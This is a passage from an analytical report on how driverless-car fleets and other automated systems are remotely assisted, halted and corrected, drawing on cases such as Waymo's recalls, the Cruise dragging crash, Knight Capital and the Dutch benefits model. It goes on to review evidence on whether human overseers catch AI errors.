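| Motional | 300 milliseconds to staff, 80 back to the vehicle |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length matters much more when someone is steering the car remotely than when it is stopped and waiting for an answer that takes, in Waymo's words, "a matter of seconds".

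The inquiries have nonetheless focused heavily on where the staff are. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office objects to the extra latency and to the agents' lack of US driving licences, and the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Transportation Department to investigate the use of foreign staff. Training in local road rules is a reasonable concern, since an agent's bad advice can get past the car's own checks. One Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. But the extra tenth of a second of latency matters little if a car has to wait minutes for an agent to answer.

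The rate at which the cars ask for help would be more informative, but all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. It also says a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed. Cars with a high request rate could therefore be more cautious than cars with a low one, which may be driving on when they should ask.

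Motional reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its software has become better at driving around such obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

### How 70 agents can fall behind

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how many requests need an answer and how long each answer takes. The request figures in the following example are assumptions, not Waymo's data.

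Suppose that all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each needs help once every two hours, and each request takes an agent one minute. The fleet then makes 1,500 requests an hour, or 25 a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy. Seventy agents could handle 2.8 times as many requests.

If requests rise tenfold, the fleet needs 250 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 70 requests a minute, so at first about 180 more cars a minute join the queue. The queue then grows more slowly, because a stopped car that is already waiting doesn't make new requests. Every car that is still driving asks once every 12 minutes, so if *W* cars are waiting or getting help, the queue stops growing when

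(3,000 − *W*) / 12 = 70.

This gives *W* = 2,160. About 750 cars would be stopped after five minutes and 1,200 after ten, and the number would eventually approach 2,160. At that point, a car that had just stopped would wait about 31 minutes for an answer.

The result depends heavily on how many problems the cars can solve by themselves. If they resolved 90% of these requests without waiting for an agent, the tenfold rise would keep only 25 agents busy, with no noticeable queue. But an unusual event can make requests harder as well as more frequent. If each answer took two minutes instead of one, 70 agents could handle only a 1.4-fold rise in requests.

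Something like this happened during the San Francisco blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, is quoted in the Cyprus Mail as wanting the federal government to make sure that backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures. The blackout suggests that such a rule should test staffing at peak demand, because staffing levels that work on an average day show little about whether they would be enough at the peak.

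The calculation for a real fleet requires the number of requests per vehicle-hour, the share that need a human answer, the time per answer and the longest waits. Waymo withholds its request rates and operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential business information, and gives no exact figure for its average response time. Blasting News (2026) reports that Waymo also declined to say how often its roadside teams have to help stuck cars.

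Waymo had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD examine its remote assistance programme in 2025. Waymo says the auditors visited a site and confirmed that training and daily practice followed the industry guide. It doesn't mention a test of how the programme handles a surge in requests.

Senator Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for latency, staff qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If the reports included waiting times, regulators could see whether a company had enough staff for its fleet.

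### How long a car takes to stop safely

If help doesn't arrive, a driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Aurora says its lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answered its request for help. Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection. None of the five companies says in its letter how long this takes or how far the vehicle travels in the meantime.

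Stopping time could be a misleading measure of controllability, because the quickest stop isn't always the safest. At 25 mph, a car braking moderately can stop in its lane in about four seconds, while finding a free space at the kerb may take a minute. But another driver may run into a car stopped in its lane, or an ambulance may be unable to pass. Under TS 8200, a stop that leads to unwanted consequences isn't a safe state. A useful measure would therefore record how quickly the car stopped, where it stopped and how long it stayed there.

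California's new rules also require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials send an electronic order to clear an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. This limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car boxed in by fire engines may take much longer to get out.

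## Cases in which a deployed system had to be stopped or corrected

Stopping a faulty system is usually much quicker than correcting it. In 2012 a trading firm took 45 minutes to stop software that was losing it about $10 million a minute. Waymo took its cars off motorways a day after seven of them drove into roadworks, but the software fix that followed lasted less than six months. Dutch benefits officials could have switched off a flawed risk model at any time, but they used it from 2013 to 2020.

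### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the stock market. The software responsible was rule-based and used no machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in an enforcement order of October 2013.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a new stock exchange programme, and this code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight's programmers had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they hadn't tested Power Peg afterwards.

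In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the flag started the new code on those seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept buying and selling after customers' orders were filled.

From about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before trading began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The emails could have served as a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

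Knight's engineers then looked for the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. That left only the old code on those servers, so the flag started Power Peg on them too and made the problem worse. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but it helps only if the previous version is safe to run.

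The router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks by the time Knight stopped it. The firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any point, but the firm had no adequate procedure for deciding when to do so. The account that held the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the router. The positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that pace, a connected limit would have automatically stopped the orders in about a second.

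### The Cruise car that tried to pull over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Clearing the lane makes sense after a light side impact, so the car drove on toward what its software classified as a minimal risk condition. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software didn't keep track of them. The car stopped for good only because the software interpreted a mismatch in wheel speeds as a mechanical fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would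 have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

Remote staff had no realistic chance of preventing the dragging. The car covered 20 feet without exceeding 7.7 mph, which takes at least 1.8 seconds and somewhat longer from a standstill, so even an agent who was already watching would barely have had time to understand what was happening. The only effective safeguard would have been a different software rule, such as keeping the car stopped after any collision it couldn't classify with confidence.

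Cruise introduced a rule of this kind in November, when it recalled 950 cars. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver, so they could easily have driven that far without Cruise discovering the fault.

The rest of the fleet kept driving for more than three weeks, largely because of how Cruise dealt with regulators. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met city, state and federal officials on 3 October. In those meetings, staff planned to show the dragging by playing the full video and didn't mention it aloud, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it.

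California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it received the full video ten days later, after learning of the dragging from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that employees had set out to mislead them. That finding looks generous, since in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

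Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again, so its fix went untested. Cyprus Mail traces the company's end to the loss of its permit after the crash, but General Motors, which owned Cruise, cited cost and competition when it stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Who got Waymo's cars off the road in the blackout

During the blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars overwhelmed their remote staff with requests to confirm that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Each car stopped as designed, and the difficulty was getting the cars moving again rather than stopping them.

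Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, uses Mayor Daniel Lurie's text messages to reconstruct the evening when Waymo paused its service. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that the service was still running. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote to the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Lurie apparently didn't learn this right away, because at 8:24 p.m. he was still asking whether the cars were completely off the roads. Mawakana replied that all trips had ended and that the cars had pulled over or were returning to base. She added that her teams had cleared the places he had reported before 7 p.m. and should have told him.

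Pausing the service prevents new trips, but a car already waiting at a dark junction still needs either an answer from an agent or a person to drive it away. According to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, a Fast Company investigation based on hundreds of pages of city records reported that seven Waymo cars blocked a street at Alamo Square and six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf. Dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo took almost three hours in total, an average of nearly six minutes each.

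The city could see where the cars were stuck, but it depended on Waymo to move them. According to GSMinfo, police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo car so that it contacts support. This workaround helps with a single car, but does little when dozens are stuck at once and support cannot keep up.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they hadn't needed human confirmation. He is probably right about the jams, though Waymo's update for regional outages should help prevent them while keeping human confirmation on ordinary days. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Cyprus Mail that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow" and that an earthquake would have been a real problem. He and Missy Cummings want companies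 to get additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

Waymo's update deals with traffic lights, but other events can also confuse the cars. The mayor's office now considers robotaxis reliable in normal conditions but not in unusual ones. GSMinfo reports that the city uses geofences, digital boundaries that the cars don't cross, to keep them away from large events.

### Waymo's recalls since December 2025

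Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update or restrict it remotely, so it doesn't have to persuade owners to bring cars to a workshop. This should make its recalls about as easy as recalls get. Five of them since December 2025 concern the way its cars respond to other people or to hazards on the road:

| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving past stopped school buses | New software |
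| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entering construction zones on motorways | No motorway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed motorway lanes | No motorway driving |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off despite an officer's hand signals | New software |

As with Avride's recall, a filing date can come well after the fix.

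### Why the school-bus fix wasn't enough

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In August 2025 Waymo finished a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this interfered with an older feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on to get out of the way because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus.

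The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, which may be the same event, in which the car drove around the front of a bus and passed close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

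Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The correction took eight weeks from the first known event, and the cars drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. No car hit anyone while passing a bus.

Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses in the meantime. On 20 November the Austin school district asked the company to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district says Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year. Waymo has attributed 12 citations to the August software, all from before 15 November, so at least eight of the 20 must have had a different cause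 or come later.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a query to remote assistance to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

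The November update couldn't have prevented this, because the software had stopped correctly and sent the right question to a human agent, who introduced the error. The agent was in Michigan, so the case also weakens the argument that Waymo's main problem is staff abroad who don't know American roads.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers are an imperfect benchmark here. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't include a comparison with Waymo's cars. That comparison would require counting both the stopped buses the cars met and those they passed.

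On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

Both statements can be true. The November 2025 update evidently didn't solve the problem, but later changes may have. Waymo received the 12 citations over about seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of term between the end of March and early November. A total of zero is therefore good evidence of improvement, provided that bus cameras and police monitored traffic as closely as before. That may well be true in Austin, where the bus in the January case had cameras to record passing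 cars. In a city without such cameras, violations could go uncited.

### A flooded road and a remedy that took longer

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flooding recall began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

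Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets despite the restriction, so in May the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower ones that the recall didn't cover. A restriction based on weather forecasts and maps also depends on predicting which streets will flood, which is hard in a sudden storm.

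Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA acknowledged the filing but told the company to submit an amended report describing the remedy. In this case the car's sensors had worked, but the car responded wrongly to what they detected. The software has to judge how deep the water is, which human drivers often get wrong too. A simpler rule, stopping for every puddle, would leave cars blocking roads in ordinary rain.

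### Construction zones and the motorway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on motorways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks, the first such incidents in the recall report. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the information its cars received about closures.

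On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. That month, Elliot Slade and his fiancée rode through roadworks while police chased their car. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up and that he thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the motorway and pulled into a residential area.

Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted motorway driving again, this time until engineers had found the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) identifies two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. For example, a car swerving away from a slow lorry may treat the gap between two cones as safer.

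Waymo started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to motorways on 25 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. In September it extended its motorway service to Austin.

Despite the fix, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three followed on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. It went onto the hard shoulder, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After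 A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all motorways in the state on 11 November. The department called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department as saying that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work and that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

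The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped driverless motorway trips in its other markets too. It told the Associated Press (2026) that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It continued to test on motorways with a specialist at the wheel.

"Isolated" could be accurate if it means a tiny share of trips. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week but hasn't said how many use motorways, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate. The word fits the timing less well, since 13 incursions in April and May were followed by a recall and then at least 11 more similar incidents within six weeks. Waymo's published crash comparison can't show whether the incidents were isolated, because it excludes motorways and counts only crashes.

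Koopman welcomed the ban, calling it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Riggs maintained that automated cars are still safer than human drivers, but conceded that they often can't understand context. Both can be right, since a fleet may crash rarely overall and still have one habit that endangers road workers enough to justify keeping it off certain roads.

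On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The first concerned closed motorway lanes, and Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final remedy as of 30 November. The second followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had been following the officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the fleet by 6 November, but it is too early to say whether that fix will last.

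### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and one of the characteristics it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see why the model had given them high scores.

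A high score could do so much harm partly because the administration withdrew the entire allowance from parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also often refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. Many families lost savings, jobs or homes.

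Parents could also become suspects without being flagged by the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them, often without evidence against any particular family. It is unclear how many of the tens of thousands of victims came under suspicion because of the model. Switching it off would have removed one source of false accusations, but it would not have changed the rule that made them ruinous.

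People inside and outside the administration noticed the injustice years before it ended:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The administration stops payments to hundreds of parents who use one childminding agency |
| March 2017 | An internal legal adviser writes that the administration acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman publishes a report on 232 affected families and also recommends compensation |
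| October 2019 | The highest administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing rule, which it had previously upheld |
| July 2020 | The data protection authority finds that the use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary committee publishes *Unprecedented Injustice* |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |

The tax administration stopped using the model in 2020. Its own adviser had given correct advice in a memo three years earlier, but her superiors set it aside, and parliament didn't see it until autumn 2020. The ombudsman could recommend compensation but not order it. The courts could have helped individual parents, but until 2019 they accepted the administration's strict reading of the law. The parliamentary committee therefore criticised ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax administration.

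Parents could hardly have discovered the model's role by themselves. The demands for money they received didn't include the model's score, and the officials who reviewed their files couldn't have explained it. A successful appeal corrected only that parent's case, without changing the model.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Compensating the parents has taken years longer than the government first suggested, because officials have to reconstruct what happened to each family. A software update, which can change how every car in a fleet behaves within a month, cannot return a family's house or make up for the years they lived with the debt.

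### Why some corrections take so much longer

The cases differ far more in how long it took to correct the fault than in how hard it was to switch the system off.

| Case | Time until a halt | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | The firm lost its independence |
| Cruise | 24 days for the whole fleet | Recall after five weeks, never tested in driverless service |
| Waymo, blackout | Hours | New instructions for regional outages |
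| Waymo, school buses | No halt | First fix after eight weeks, with more violations afterwards |
| Waymo, construction zones | One day after the May incidents | Unfinished more than seven months after the first incursion |
| Dutch benefits model | About seven years | Compensation continued long after the model's end |

Controlling a single machine depends mainly on whether anyone can act before the harm is done. Nobody could in the Cruise crash, so the car had to respond correctly on its own. At Knight, people had enough time to limit the damage, but a computer could have limited it far sooner.

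A company that runs its own fleet can halt it quickly, and Waymo has done so repeatedly. Waymo's cars also share software, so one faulty release can cause the same violation in several cities within weeks, whereas a human driver who misjudges a school bus doesn't spread that error to 3,000 other drivers. Halting a fleet also takes planning, because hundreds of cars stopped in the wrong places can cause damage.

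Correcting a behaviour is harder because engineers usually fix the cause they have found, and the same behaviour can have other causes. The school-bus update addressed cases in which the software classified the car as being in the way, but not cases in which an agent gave a wrong answer. Restrictions are more dependable. A car that doesn't drive on motorways can't enter a motorway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software. But the company loses business during a restriction, which gives it a strong incentive to declare a fix finished. That is a good reason to let somebody else judge when the cars can return, as California now does.

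Who can order a deployed system to be stopped or corrected varies from place to place. Texas regulates driverless cars at state level, so Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses, and Waymo could refuse. California's DMV could order driverless cars off the motorway, but in 2023 it took three weeks to act against Cruise after an incident because the company hadn't clearly told it what had happened.

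The Dutch model would have been the easiest of these systems to stop. Shutting it down would not have stranded passengers or left open positions to sell, and officials could have kept choosing applications to review without it. But the people who knew about the harm couldn't order the model stopped, and the officials who could had little reason to, because they saw the money recovered from parents as a sign that the fight against fraud was working.

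## Whether human overseers catch the errors

People who review a system's output miss many of its errors, especially if the system is usually right. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when an AI suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Better design can improve oversight, but few proposed remedies have strong evidence behind them.

### What Article 14 requires

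Many rules on AI rely on a person to notice and correct a system's mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing policies often assume this will happen automatically. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare.

European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the duty. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

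- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

As an extra safeguard for systems that identify people remotely, such as live face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police are among the most obvious users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

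Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could have a trained radiologist, a clear display and a working off switch without knowing what share of wrong outputs the radiologist notices. A court might still decide that the article's word "effectively" requires evidence of that share.

### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

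| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate overall score on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the two rates, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did about that well.

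The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, which hints that the less experienced radiologists were relying on them then too and would have scored lower without them. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore probably overstates how much worse bad advice is than no advice. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same care.

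AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a later experiment that measured missed cancers more directly. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers, which suggests that some of them never properly examined the evidence that contradicted the AI.

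Warning people may not be enough to make them catch AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. This casts doubt on the part of Article 14 that relies on awareness of automation bias.

### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

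The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well or repay.

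Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two of these applicants, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

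Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided without a model favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model didn't reduce bias based on nationality.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. The researchers therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

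People can ignore most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. Suppose employers make 1,000 hiring choices between a man and a woman that would otherwise split evenly, and a model raises the man's chance of being chosen by five percentage points. Employers then hire 550 men and 450 women, although nobody could detect the model's influence in any single choice.

The stakes were only a few euros, and adding up numbers isn't much like a job. But a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, had a similar general result. People chose whom to interview from a group of candidates, four of whom had equal credentials. When simulated AI recommendations were racially biased, people's choices tended to reflect that bias.

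### When a person makes the system worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives an example from the research, in which the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. The combination was 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than AI alone. The marketing site Martech Zone misreads the research when it reports that the combination was worse "than either working alone".

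MIT Sloan describes another example, in which people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. The pooled results follow the same pattern, with gains where people were better than the AI and losses where they were worse. Someone who is better at the task than the system can tell when to overrule it. This is awkward for oversight, since organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff.

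The pooled average accuracy doesn't measure whether overseers stop the rare error that would kill someone. An overseer who does may still be worth having, even if they wrongly overrule a few harmless decisions.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its experimental driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

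The software detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier positions. It also couldn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over.

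The operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the car had alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Like the takeover times in simulator studies, her response time shows how fast someone reacts to an alarm, but not whether they will notice an error when no alarm sounds.

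The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. If the car made one dangerous error in every 1,000 runs, an operator who looked away a third of the time would have a 98% chance of completing 73 runs without missing one, so she would learn from experience that looking away was safe. At that error rate, operators who behaved like this would miss about 17 errors across 50,000 runs. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to catch each remaining failure.

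Uber could have done much more to prevent the collision. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators per car from two to one. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, even though occasional checks over 11 months had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations that Volvo simulated. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

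### What an override rate can and can't show

In hospitals, a simple measure of oversight is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians reject. In the German mammography study, radiologists rejected 52% of the "safety net" warnings. Data on cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are not yet available, will make it clearer how many of the rejected warnings were right.

A high override rate can be a sign of good judgement. Only 12% of the alerts from Epic's original sepsis model were correct in the Michigan test, so clinicians who made no mistakes would have overridden the other 88%.

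A high override rate can also be a sign of alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because so many alerts are false. For example, two wards might each receive 100 sepsis alerts, 12 of them correct. Staff on the first ward check every patient and accept the 12 correct alerts. Staff on the second are worn out and accept 12 alerts roughly at random, which on average include only one or two of the correct ones. Both wards override 88% of their alerts, but the second has dismissed alerts for ten or eleven patients who needed treatment.

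To find out whether a ward's staff were right to reject alerts, a hospital would have to review a sample of the rejected alerts and check what happened to those patients. A low override rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be accurate or the staff may be approving whatever it recommends.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. He drew on evidence that people often can't do the job these rules give them. An agency can still defend a flawed or controversial system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When an error gets through, that person is likely to take the blame instead of whoever chose or built the system.

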